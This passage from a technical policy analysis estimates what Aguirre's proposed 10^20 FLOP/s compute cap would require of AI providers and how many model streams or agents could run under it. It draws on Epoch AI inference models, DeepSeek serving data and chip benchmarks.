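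Google DeepMind and Meta have probably grown too, but there is no comparable evidence about their share of their parent companies' chips. Google expects to use just over half of its AI computing for its cloud business in 2026, about the same share as in 2025.

### What compliance would require

The fleets at the end of 2025 are the most reliable basis for working out what a provider would have to do under each version of the cap.

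If a company's whole fleet had to fit under the cap, the five developers would have to give up between 84% (SpaceXAI) and 94% (OpenAI) of their capacity under the 16-bit reading, or between 92% and 97% under the 8-bit reading. Google and Meta would face larger cuts if the law counted the parent company. Google's 3.42 million running H100-equivalents had 34 times the capacity allowed by the cap under the 16-bit reading, or 68 times under the 8-bit reading. About half of them served its cloud business, though, and some of those would count toward the companies that rented them.

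A company rule that covered only inference would still require OpenAI to give up 88% of its serving fleet under the 16-bit reading, or 94% under the 8-bit reading. OpenAI has around a billion users. If they all used the service equally, it could keep serving about 116 million or 58 million of them, respectively. It could instead serve all of them with a smaller model, but a model with 100 billion active parameters would have to shrink to about 12 billion or 6 billion, and its answers would presumably get worse.

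OpenAI could also license its models to other companies, each with its own allowance of 10^20 FLOP/s. Microsoft already runs OpenAI's models on its own chips, and it no longer shares the revenue with OpenAI since they renegotiated their contract in April 2026. Nine independent licensees, or 17 under the 8-bit reading, could provide all the service that OpenAI provided at the end of 2025. A cap on each company might therefore move work to other companies more than it reduces total use of the models, unless the law also counted licensees' use toward the developer's cap.

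If the rule capped each model's total inference, licensing would not help, because OpenAI and Microsoft would have to share 10^20 FLOP/s for each model. If the chips serving OpenAI's models could run at 13 or 26 times the cap, the companies would need at least 13 or 26 equally popular models to keep every chip in use. In practice, customers prefer a few models, and the companies would have to ration access to those.

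These cuts assume that the law counts chips at their rated speed. If it counted only the operations that a model performs, the limit would be much looser. Divided among a billion users, 10^20 FLOP/s is 10^11 FLOP/s each, enough for a model with 100 billion active parameters to process one token every two seconds. That is about 43,000 tokens per user per day, probably more than the average chat user needs. But people don't spread their use evenly over the day, and chips generating text usually perform far fewer operations than their ratings allow, so a provider needs many more chips than this calculation implies.

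A connected-system rule would leave ordinary chat almost untouched, and OpenAI could keep its entire fleet as long as it didn't connect too many of its chips into one system. The rule would mainly affect OpenAI's own work. The company could not use more than a seventeenth of its fleet (a thirty-fifth under the 8-bit reading) to run a single group of agents working together on research. It might also have to limit reinforcement learning, because each round of answers depends on what the model learned from earlier rounds. Under Aguirre's definition, a long run would therefore seem to count as one connected series of outputs, and a run on more chips than the cap allows could break the limit before anyone used the finished model.

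The obvious objection to the company and model rules is that they would shut down most of today's AI services, including many harmless conversations, to prevent a kind of system that those conversations don't create. The objection is strong when the law counts rated speed. It already applied at the start of 2025, when OpenAI's whole fleet was about four times the cap under the 16-bit reading.

Aguirre can reply that he never meant the cap to work this way. In *Keep the Future Human*, he says governments must prohibit some developments, mainly a runaway to superintelligence, but he wants institutions to manage the general and powerful AI systems "which we already have". He describes the plan as "minimally invasive" because only a few large companies would face requirements. No model had reached his cap on total computing when he proposed it, which also suggests that he wanted to stop future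 systems without withdrawing existing ones. These points favor the connected-system rule. A regulator that chose a broader rule could raise the limit, since Aguirre calls 10^20 FLOP/s a starting value.

A connected-system rule would be very hard to check, which conflicts with Aguirre's aim of limits that are "as unambiguous as possible" and practical to verify. His own argument also offers some support for applying the cap to a whole company, which would make the same number much more restrictive. He concedes that a limit on computing is unlikely to prevent AGI powerful enough to disrupt society unless the limit is "quite low". But he relies mainly on liability and licensing to prevent AGI, so his plan doesn't depend on a cap strict enough to do it alone.

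## How many copies of a model could run at once under the cap?

A site at the cap could run between 165,000 and 6.6 million copies of the large language model Kimi K2.6 at once under the 16-bit reading, or between 83,000 and 3.3 million under the 8-bit reading. Kimi K2.6 is an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The figures are for Nvidia Blackwell chips, with each copy writing 35 tokens per second. The low figures apply if each copy reads a prompt of 128,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, for every 1,000 tokens it writes. The high figures apply if the prompt is 8,000 tokens.

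A "copy" here means a stream, one of many sequences of output that a model generates at the same time on the same chips. All the streams share one set of weights. Kimi K2.6's trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits each, and a rack of 72 GB200 chips has 13.4 terabytes of memory. The weights therefore fit on one rack, which could serve more than 11,000 streams at a time with short prompts.

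### The simple bound

The first way to count streams is to divide the cap by the arithmetic needed to write one token, about 2 FLOP for each active parameter (each parameter that the model uses for that token). Kimi K2.6 is a "mixture of experts", which means that most of its weights are in separate groups (the experts) and the model picks a few groups for each token. Epoch AI gives it 32 billion active parameters out of a trillion, so each token takes about 64 billion FLOP:

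- 10^20 ÷ (6.4 × 10^10) ≈ 1.6 billion tokens per second
- 1.6 billion ÷ 35 ≈ 45 million streams

The speed of 35 tokens per second is Epoch AI's rough estimate of the slowest service that users find acceptable.

This bound leaves out most of the computation, including reading prompts and relating each token to the text before it. It also assumes that the chips always calculate at full speed, but in practice they often wait for data.

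### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A model handles a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processes all the tokens of the prompt in parallel. For each token, it saves some intermediate results, called keys and values, so it doesn't have to recalculate them when later tokens refer back to that token. These saved results are the stored context, or KV cache.

Every prompt token requires at least as much arithmetic as an output token. Epoch AI cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, in which the average request has about 6,000 tokens of input and 800 of output. Epoch AI rounds these up to 8,000 and 1,000. At eight input tokens per output token, the cap allows about 174 million output tokens per second, or 5 million streams.

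Attention, the calculation that relates a token to earlier ones, adds to this. Epoch AI calculates its cost during prefill as:

attention FLOP per token = 2 × (d_k + d_v) × context length × heads × layers

A model consists of many layers, and each layer has several "heads" that separately compare the token with its context. The number of layers, the number of heads, and the lengths of the keys and values (d_k and d_v) are fixed for a given model, but the context length varies. With 8,000 tokens of context, Epoch AI's figures imply that attention adds about a fifth to the 64 billion FLOP per token used for the weights. With 128,000 tokens, attention takes 16 times as much arithmetic, which is more than three times the amount used for the weights. The prompt also has 16 times as many tokens, so reading it takes more than 50 times as much arithmetic in total.

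In the second stage, decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time because each token depends on the one before. For each token, the chips have to fetch weights from memory again. A GB200 rack serving only one stream would fetch about 16 gigabytes of weights per token (32 billion parameters at half a byte each). At the rack's rated 576 terabytes per second, this would take about 300 times as long as the arithmetic, so the processors would be idle almost all the time.

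Providers reduce this waste through batching. The rack generates the next token for many streams at once, reading the weights once for all of them. A large batch needs nearly all 500 gigabytes of weights, because different tokens use different experts, but that one read serves hundreds of streams. The chips must still read each stream's stored context separately. A context of 8,000 tokens takes up about 280 megabytes, and the chips read all of it for every new token in that stream.

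### Epoch AI's model of token supply

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* combines these requirements to estimate how many tokens the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6. It assumes that each stage takes as long as the slower of its arithmetic and its data transfers. The times below are for a GB200 rack processing a batch of B requests, each with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output.

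| Stage | Arithmetic (milliseconds) | Moving data (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 1 × B | 0.9 + 0.0005 × B |
| Decode, all 1,000 tokens | 0.3 × B to 0.5 × B | 868 + 0.5 × B |

Decode arithmetic is given as a range because Epoch AI derives 0.3 but uses 0.5 when it adds up the stages. Part of that arithmetic comes from the way Kimi K2.6 compresses its stored context. Compression makes attention take three to four times as much computation during decode, but it greatly reduces the data the chips read.

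Prefill is limited by arithmetic and decode by memory, so a provider can run them together, using processors that would otherwise wait during decode to process the next batch of prompts. With this technique, called chunked prefill, the whole cycle takes the longer of 1.5 × B milliseconds and 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds, where B is the batch size. The two are equal at a batch of about 870. Below that size, adding streams raises the rack's total output because each fetch of the weights serves more of them. Above it, the processors are fully busy, and adding streams only slows each one down. When the processors are fully busy, the rack produces 1,000 tokens every 1.5 milliseconds, or about 670,000 per second. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, they are already fully busy at a batch of 130.

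Epoch AI also allows for speculative decoding, in which a small draft model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. Each correct prediction saves a pass, and together these savings triple decode output when memory is the bottleneck. Prefill doesn't speed up, so output over both stages rises by a factor of only 1.6 to 2. There is little or no gain once the processors are fully used. With a more detailed treatment of attention, Epoch AI estimates 610,000 to 640,000 tokens per second for one GB200 rack.

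Real systems are slower, so Epoch AI adjusted its model to fit 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5, an earlier version that seems to have the same architecture. The runs come from InferenceX, a public benchmark by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. According to SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*, every result links to the script and log that produced it, so others can repeat the test. In the best fit, chips reach 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed, with a delay of 5 milliseconds per token. The 30% also covers the time chips spend exchanging data with each other. After these corrections, a GB200 rack produces about 400,000 tokens per second.

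That figure comes from applying the model beyond its data. Before the correction, the model overestimated the measured runs by a factor of five on average. The error was smaller for runs with high output, but even the largest of those used far less hardware than a full rack of 72 chips. The estimate could therefore be off by more than the good fit suggests.

Epoch AI counts 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 GB300 racks sold by the end of 2025. It estimates that together they could generate 20 billion tokens per second with 8,000-token prompts, 6 billion with 25,000-token prompts and 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. Coding agents' prompts average about 25,000 tokens, though long coding sessions can reach several hundred thousand.

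### The number of streams under the cap

Those racks have a combined rating of about 4.2 × 10^22 operations per second at 4 bits, 1.7 × 10^22 at 8 bits and 8.6 × 10^21 at 16 bits. The cap is therefore 0.24%, 0.58% or 1.16% of the total, depending on which number format the law counts. The number of streams is that share of the racks' output divided by 35 tokens per second.

| Prompt length | Output of all the racks, tokens per second | Streams at the cap, 16-bit | Streams at the cap, 8-bit | Streams at the cap, 4-bit |
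|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 6.6 million | 3.3 million | 1.4 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 2.0 million | 990,000 | 410,000 |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 165,000 | 83,000 | 34,000 |

The streams would fit in a GB200 rack's 13.4 terabytes of memory. With 8,000-token prompts, the stored contexts of 11,400 streams take up a little over 3 terabytes. With 128,000-token prompts, each context is far larger, but a rack would serve only about 300 streams.

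A second table shows why the count for short prompts is so far below the simple bound. It uses the 4-bit rating because Kimi K2.6 does most of its arithmetic at 4 bits in Epoch AI's model.

| What the calculation includes | Streams at the cap |
|---|---|
| Writing output and nothing else | 45 million |
| Reading eight prompt tokens for each output token | 5.0 million |
| Attention, on GB200s at full rated speed | 2.5 million |
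| Measured inefficiencies | 1.6 million |
| The real mix of GB200s and GB300s | 1.4 million |

Processing the prompt accounts for most of the gap. The last step lowers the count because a GB300's 4-bit rating is 50% higher than a GB200's, but Epoch AI's totals imply that a GB300 rack generates only about a tenth more tokens. Fewer GB300s fit under the cap, and their extra output doesn't make up the difference.

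The number format the law counts doesn't affect how the model runs. Counting 16-bit operations allows more streams only because it allows more racks, 556 compared with 278 for 8-bit operations. Those 556 racks can perform far more than 10^20 operations per second in 4-bit arithmetic.

The result changes if the law counts the operations a system actually performs, as Aguirre's definition suggests. Epoch AI's figures imply that each output token takes about 0.8 trillion FLOP with an 8,000-token prompt, including the token's share of reading the prompt. If operations in all number formats count equally, the cap allows about 3.6 million streams. A provider running 6.6 million streams would be within a limit on 16-bit rated speed but at nearly twice the level allowed by a limit on operations performed.

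### A check against DeepSeek's service

In the 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025, the V3 and R1 models of the Chinese developer DeepSeek processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens in real use, according to *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025). They ran on an average of 226.75 servers, each with eight H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower links between chips but the same rated speed at 16 and 8 bits.

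The published copies of these statistics differ on whether the average speeds, 73,700 input tokens and 14,800 output tokens per second, are for each H800 or each server. *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* gives them per H800, while Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) and the front page of DeepSeek's own repository, *open infra index*, give them per server. The daily totals show that the per-server version is right. At those speeds, DeepSeek would have needed about 95 servers to read 608 billion tokens in a day and 131 to write 168 billion, for a total of 226 or 227, which matches the reported average.

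DeepSeek's whole service generated 1.94 million tokens per second on 1,814 chips, or about 1,070 per chip, including the chips that only process prompts. The cap equals 101,000 H800s if it counts 16-bit operations and 50,500 if it counts 8-bit operations. At DeepSeek's rate, those chips would generate 108 million or 54 million tokens per second, enough for 3.1 million or 1.5 million streams at 35 tokens per second. DeepSeek's own streams ran at 20 to 22 tokens per second, which would allow about 5.2 million or 2.6 million streams under the cap.

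At equal speed per stream, these counts are a little under half of the 6.6 million and 3.3 million derived from Epoch AI's model. DeepSeek's workload was also lighter. It read fewer than four tokens for each one it wrote, more than half of the tokens it read came from storage, and its average context was 4,989 tokens. But DeepSeek's models use 37 billion parameters for each token, slightly more than Kimi K2.6's 32 billion, and H800s can't calculate with 4-bit numbers. The Chinese technology site 智东西 (2025) reports that DeepSeek served the models at the same precision it used in training, mostly 8-bit.

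Better serving methods may explain much of the remaining gap. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing therefore supported about 1.8 times as much work as a year earlier. Given these differences, a roughly twofold gap suggests that Epoch AI's estimate for short prompts is the right order of magnitude. DeepSeek's figures can't be used to check the estimates for long prompts.

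Outside engineers have reached similar speeds with DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek's 14,800 output tokens per second per server come to 1,850 per chip, counting only the chips that generate output. SGLang Team's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 22,300 per eight-chip server on 96 H100s, or about 2,800 per chip, with prompts of 2,000 tokens. vLLM, another open-source project for running models, reports 2,200 per H200, up from about 1,500 in earlier tests. It attributes the increase to better software, so the number of streams under a fixed cap can grow by almost half without new chips.

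DeepSeek's statistics also show that a busy service can leave about 90% of its chips' rated speed unused. At 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, processing the uncached input and generating the output took about 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP that day. The chips could have performed ten times as many at their rated 8-bit speed. Including attention would raise the share used above 10%, but probably not by much with such short contexts.

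### Model size and speed

Kimi K2.6 was the most capable open model on Epoch AI's index in May 2026, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025. Developers don't publish the size of their leading closed models. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) guess in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* that GPT-5 has 50 billion to 300 billion active parameters. The table's figures are based on the assumption that output is inversely proportional to active parameters, with 8,000-token prompts and 35 tokens per second.

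| Active parameters | Simple bound | Streams at the cap, 16-bit | Streams at the cap, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion (Kimi K2.6) | 45 million | 6.6 million | 3.3 million |
| 50 billion | 29 million | 4.2 million | 2.1 million |
| 100 billion | 14 million | 2.1 million | 1.1 million |
| 300 billion | 4.8 million | 700,000 | 350,000 |

The proportion is only approximate, because the cost of attention depends on other features of a model's design.

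Prices also give an indication for the newest models. OpenAI charges 7.5 times as much per output token for GPT-5.5 as Moonshot charges for Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that half of OpenAI's price is profit, while Moonshot sells close to cost. If so, a GPT-5.5 token costs almost four times as much to produce, and the cap would allow about a quarter as many streams, or 1.8 million under the 16-bit reading and 900,000 under the 8-bit reading. The choice of model can make an even larger difference. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the chips produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones.

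These corrections make a cap on each model stricter than the simple arithmetic suggests. By that arithmetic, a model with 100 billion active parameters that writes 50 tokens per second in each chat could run ten million chats at once. If the law counts rated speed and the chats have 8,000-token prompts, the model reaches the cap at about 1.5 million chats in 16-bit precision, or 740,000 in 8-bit.

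The number of streams also depends on how fast each one runs. When Epoch AI checked in 2026, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 ran at about 30 to 35 tokens per second, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 at 40 to 45, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 50 to 60. If total output stays the same, raising the speed of each Kimi K2.6 stream from 35 to 55 tokens per second cuts the number of streams from 6.6 million to 4.2 million under the 16-bit reading, and from 3.3 million to 2.1 million under the 8-bit reading.

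At much higher speeds, total output also falls because the provider has to use smaller batches. In Epoch AI's model before the corrections, a GB200 rack with a batch of 100 generates about 109,000 tokens per second, a sixth of its maximum. A developer that wanted a few very fast agents would therefore get much less text from the same chips.

### Reuse of stored context

Epoch AI treats every request as a single exchange in which the model reads the whole prompt from the beginning, but agents rarely work that way. A coding agent reads some files, runs a test, reads the result and continues, sending the model the whole session history at each step. If the provider has kept the context from the previous step, the model needs to process only the new tokens.

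The saving is largest for long prompts. At 128,000 tokens, Kimi K2.6's stored context takes up about 4.5 gigabytes, and a stream that writes 35 tokens per second has to read all of it 35 times a second. At 30% of its rated memory speed, a rack could do this for about 1,000 streams after allowing for the weights, more than three times the roughly 300 that Epoch AI's estimate implies. Complete reuse would therefore raise the number of long-context streams allowed under the cap from roughly 165,000 to 550,000 under the 16-bit reading, and from roughly 83,000 to 275,000 under the 8-bit reading. Speculative decoding could raise these numbers further.

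Complete reuse is an upper limit because the model has to read every new file or test result at least once. A paused agent's context also takes up storage until the agent resumes, and the provider has to send the next request to the chips that hold that context. SemiAnalysis now has a test for this kind of work, AgentX, which replays the structure of recorded coding sessions, including their pauses, their growing histories and the extra agents that some sessions start. SemiAnalysis warns that reuse "collapses" if the steps of one session go to different machines.

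### Anthropic's 30,000 agents

Few developers disclose how many agents they run, but Anthropic gave a figure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which it published in September 2026. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August, according to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

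If each agent were one Kimi K2.6 stream with an 8,000-token prompt, 30,000 agents would use 0.5% of the cap under the 16-bit reading and 0.9% under the 8-bit reading. With 128,000-token prompts and no reuse of stored context, they would use 18% and 36%, respectively.

The comparison is loose, partly because Anthropic's agents run on Claude, whose size is unknown. If each Claude stream needed six times as much computing as a Kimi K2.6 stream, 30,000 streams with long prompts and no reuse of stored context would exceed the cap under both readings. Heavy reuse would lower the total.

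The number of agents can also differ from the number of active streams, because an agent writes nothing while it waits for a program to finish and may start other agents that write in parallel. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic's monitoring system analyzed more than a billion agent decisions in August. If all of them came from these 30,000 agents, each agent made a decision about every 80 seconds. At 35 tokens per second, an agent could write 2,800 tokens in that time. If a typical decision takes fewer tokens, the agents spent part of the month waiting, and the platform had fewer than 30,000 active streams.

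Finally, the figure covers only Anthropic's most-used internal platform, so it leaves out other internal work and all customer use. Under a rule for connected systems, agents on unrelated projects would count separately, so the total for any one system could be much lower. At most, the figure supports the conclusion that a leading developer's main group of research agents was probably below the cap in August 2026, perhaps far below it.

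### Streams and workers

The number of human workers that one stream could replace depends on how the two are compared. A stream that writes 35 tokens per second all day produces about 3 million tokens. Denain and colleagues put human thought at about 380 words per minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would make one stream equal to 12 or 13 people. But on software tasks from the research organization METR, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. At that rate, a stream does the work of between 0.4 and 4 people. Combining the two methods, Denain and colleagues estimate that the roughly 480,000 H100-equivalents OpenAI used for inference in 2025 could run 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Scaled to the cap, that estimate gives about 1.5 million workers under the 16-bit reading and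 740,000 under the 8-bit reading. An older method divides computing capacity by a rough estimate for the human brain, 10^15 FLOP/s, and gives only 100,000 workers at the cap. The estimate of 7 million covers only tasks that the model can already do, and Denain and colleagues note that current systems can't do many human tasks, however much computing they use.

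## Is FLOP per second a good measure of serving capacity?

FLOP per second is a fair measure of how many short chats a site can serve, but a poor measure of how many agents with long contexts it can run. A chip generating text spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, which a cap on FLOP per second doesn't account for. By Epoch AI's newest method of comparing chips, a site of GB300s at the cap could run about ten times as many long-context agents as a site of H100s at the cap.

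### Chips with equal speed and different memory

Nvidia's H100 and H200 are rated at the same FLOP per second, so the cap allows the same number of either. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, which it can read at 3.35 terabytes per second. The H200 has 141 gigabytes and can read it at 4.8 terabytes per second. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an analysis by the investment firm Wing VC, puts the H200's output at up to 1.9 times the H100's on Llama 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters.

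The H200's memory is only 1.43 times as fast as the H100's, so the rest of the gain probably comes from its larger memory capacity. At 8 bits per parameter, the weights of Llama 70B fill 70 gigabytes. That leaves 10 gigabytes for users' stored contexts on an H100 and 71 on an H200. The H200 can therefore process a much larger batch, so each read of the weights serves more users.

The H20, Nvidia's slower chip for China, is a more extreme case. Nvidia rates it at 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, about 15% of the H100's speed, but it reads memory at 4 terabytes per second, faster than the H100. If the cap counts 16-bit operations, it allows about 676,000 H20s, which together could read memory eight times as fast as 101,000 H100s. The two sites would process prompts at about the same speed, because arithmetic limits that stage, but the H20s could generate up to eight times as much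 text. The H20 site would have to be much larger, since its chips would draw almost four times as much power.

The two main Blackwell chips differ much less. The GB300 reads its memory no faster than the GB200 but has about 50% more of it, along with its higher 4-bit speed. Nvidia's *数据中心深度学习的推理性能*, a page of the company's results, includes tests of both chips in MLPerf, an industry benchmark. Dividing each result by the number of chips gives these speeds:

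| Model | GB200, tokens per second per chip | GB300, tokens per second per chip | GB300's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 215 | 271 | 26% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 6,750 | 8,660 | 28% |
| gpt-oss 120B (OpenAI's open model) | 12,200 | 14,500 | 19% |

In recorded coding sessions with another model, GLM 5.3, SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX* shows a 17% advantage for the GB300. A cap on 16-bit or 8-bit speed would treat the GB300 and GB200 as equal, an error of 17% to 28% in these tests. A cap on 4-bit speed would overstate the difference by counting a GB300 as one and a half GB200s.

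### The Inference Performance Index

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, a measure that includes memory, on 9 November. The index estimates how many requests from agents a chip can serve at once, expressed in GB300s. Each request in the index's calculation has 262,000 tokens of context already in storage and adds about 1,000 new ones, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian summary of Epoch AI's results. The result depends on the chip's arithmetic speed, supported number formats, memory size and speed, and the speed of its links to other chips.

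A rough calculation for Kimi K2.6, the model used for the stream counts above, shows how these factors combine. Its stored context takes up about 35 kilobytes per token, or 9.2 gigabytes for 262,000 tokens. The model's weights take up 500 of the 640 gigabytes of memory in a server with eight H100s, and the remaining 140 hold 15 contexts of that length, about two per chip. Eight H200s have room for 68, and their memory is fast enough to serve 65 at 35 tokens per second, about eight per chip. A rack of 72 GB300s could serve about 1,700, or 24 per chip, because its fast links let all 72 chips share one copy of the weights. These counts assume full rated memory speed and ignore the time spent on arithmetic, so real ones would be lower.

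The GB300's lead is even larger on the index. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), a company's review of recent benchmarks, reports that Epoch AI credits a GB300 with about 25 times the agent capacity of an H100, though its 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times as high. A GB300 in a rack of 72 has 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in a group of eight, although both use the same silicon. According to the Russian summary, the GB300 has 8 times the capacity of the H200, and the Rubin generation has about 2.2 times that of the GB300.

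The table combines these ratios with the number of chips that the cap allows.

| Chip | Agent capacity per chip (H100 = 1) | Site at the cap, 16-bit (H100 site = 1) | Site at the cap, 8-bit (H100 site = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| H200 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B300, in groups of 8 | 13 | 5 | 5 |
| GB300, in groups of 72 | 25 | 10 | 10 |
| Rubin | 55 | 14 | 6 |

Rubin chips could run more agents than GB300s under a cap that counts 16-bit FLOP, but fewer under one that counts 8-bit FLOP, because Nvidia increased 8-bit speed by more than agent capacity between the GB300 and Rubin. In mid-2026, Blackwell chips had 50% of the world's 8-bit computing capacity but 73% of its capacity to run agents.

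These figures are modeled, and the index does not account for software quality or the features of particular models. When Epoch AI compared the index with real runs of Kimi K3, a newer and larger model from Moonshot, GB300s produced about half of what it predicted. The ranking would still hold if other chips fell short by a similar factor, but chips with less mature software could well fall further short.

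The newer chips also do better in measured results, though by widely varying amounts. AA-AgentPerf, a benchmark by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, replays recorded coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can run before responses become too slow. Nvidia says the contexts range from 5,000 to 131,000 tokens and average about 27,000. Running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a GB300 supported 57.5 agents and an H200 only 1.4, according to Nvidia figures reported in Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*. That ratio of 41 is five times Epoch AI's estimate, even though the benchmark's contexts were much shorter.

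The size of the model probably explains part of this. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which take up 800 gigabytes at 4 bits each, so a server with eight H200s has little memory left for contexts. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and would not fit on such a server. On SemiAnalysis' AgentX test, Nvidia claims that its newer chip produces up to 15 times as much output per megawatt as H200s with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and up to 80 times as much with Kimi K3. Both figures are for the most favorable settings, and Nvidia has an interest in selling the newer chip. But the difference between them suggests that no single number can express how much better one chip is than another at serving models.

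The cap predicts serving capacity better for short chats. At the same rated speed, DeepSeek's H800s and the Blackwell chips in Epoch AI's model differed in capacity by only about a factor of two.

### Rated speed and operations performed

The counts so far include every chip at its maximum FLOP per second, even when it is partly idle. If the law counted only the operations that chips perform, a developer could own more chips under the same cap.

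Overall utilization is the number of operations the chips perform divided by the number they could have performed in the same time. It depends on how long the chips spend in each stage and on whether there are enough requests to keep them busy. Neither efficiency figure in Epoch AI's model of Kimi K2.6 measures overall utilization, because the 65% for arithmetic applies only while arithmetic is the bottleneck, and the 30% refers to memory speed.

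Epoch AI's figures imply that a GB200 rack serving 8,000-token prompts uses about 44% of its 4-bit rating. The rack generates 400,000 tokens per second, and each takes about 0.8 trillion FLOP, including its share of the prompt. That is 3.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, out of a rated 7.2 × 10^17. The estimate assumes full batches all day, which a service with quiet hours won't have. DeepSeek's real service used only about 10% of its chips' 8-bit rating.

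New chips also leave most of their arithmetic capacity unused in benchmarks. In the MLPerf test of DeepSeek R1, each GB300 generated 8,660 tokens per second. At 74 billion FLOP per token, that is 13% of the chip's rated 8-bit speed and 4% of its rated 4-bit speed, although counting attention and prompt processing would raise these figures somewhat. Throughput also depends on load. Nexithon Technologies cites results for a Vera Rubin system that generated 48,929 tokens per second with 1,536 simultaneous requests and 804 with five.

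DeepSeek's 10% can serve as an example, since its H800s have the same rated speed as H100s. At 10% utilization, an H100 performs about 1.98 × 10^14 8-bit operations per second, and:

- 10^20 ÷ (1.98 × 10^14) ≈ 505,000 H100s

Under the 16-bit reading, a cap on operations actually performed would allow about a million chips if the law counted each 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one. A cap on rated speed would allow a tenth as many under either reading. This difference could decide whether a company complies. OpenAI's serving fleet at the end of 2025 was far over the cap by rated speed under both readings. At 10% utilization, it would have performed operations at 0.9 times the cap under the 16-bit reading and 1.7 times under the 8-bit reading. OpenAI doesn't publish its utilization, so the 10% figure is only an illustration.

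Aguirre's definition supports counting operations performed, because an idle circuit contributes nothing to an output. But his approximation by cluster speed and his plan to restrict how chips connect both support using rated speed instead. The most natural reading is that the cap limits operations performed and that the hardware limit is a way to guarantee compliance, since a system cannot perform more operations than its chips can.

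That guarantee is the main argument for using rated speed. Under the 8-bit reading, a developer with 505,000 H100s at 10% utilization complies with a limit on performed operations. If it then gave the same chips more arithmetic-heavy work, such as processing long documents, and utilization rose to 65%, it would run at 6.5 times the cap without buying more chips. An inspector would have to detect this from records of what the chips were doing.

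A limit on performed operations would also count wasted ones. WEKA's *NAND Research introduces scorecard measuring graphics processor inference work* (2026), a press release from a company that sells data storage, points out that a chip can be fully busy recomputing context it had to delete from memory. WEKA and the cloud company Nebius tested this on eight B300 chips running 512 coding sessions. Nexithon Technologies reports that 60% of the prompt processing repeated earlier work when the chips had only their own memory. Adding shared storage increased the tokens written per chip to 3.7 times the original number. A developer under such a cap would therefore have a strong reason to store contexts, and could serve many more agents within the same limit.

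### Other units for a cap

The table sets each limit so that it allows 101,000 H100s, then gives the number of other chips allowed.

| Unit | Limit | H200 | H20 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit rated speed | 10^20 FLOP/s | 101,000 | 676,000 | 40,000 |
| Memory speed | 338,000 terabytes per second | 70,000 | 85,000 | 42,000 |
| Number of chips | 101,000 | 101,000 | 101,000 | 101,000 |
| Maximum power of the chips | 71 megawatts | 101,000 | 177,000 | 51,000 |

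A limit on memory speed would reflect how fast chips can write text, and it would close the gap that the H20 opens. It would be about as easy to check as a limit on rated speed, because makers publish both figures. But it would hardly change the number of GB300s, since their memory speed has grown almost exactly in step with their 16-bit speed. Most of the GB300's advantage with agents must come from other features, such as larger memory and faster links. A limit on memory speed would also do little to restrain prompt processing or training, which depend mainly on arithmetic.

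The law would also need to define memory carefully. Most AI chips read from stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) next to the processor, but some designs put the memory on the processor itself. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* gives the example of Groq's chip, which has no HBM and moves data at 150 terabytes per second, compared with 8 for Nvidia's B200. A limit on HBM speed would allow any number of Groq's chips. Another design, from the startup d-Matrix, stacks memory directly under the processor. HotHardware's *d-Matrix Claims 20x Bandwidth Density Over NVIDIA Rubin In New Chip* reports the company's claims for this design but no live demonstration.

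Tokens per second would be the most direct measure of output, and a cap on them would not loosen when software improved. Providers already record tokens for billing. But the amount of computing needed per token varies widely between models. In the MLPerf results above, one GB300 generated 271 tokens per second with Llama 405B and 14,500 with gpt-oss 120B, more than 50 times as many, though the tests used different prompts. A single limit for all models would therefore most restrict small models that need little computing. Developers could also fit more text under the limit by having their models divide it into longer tokens.

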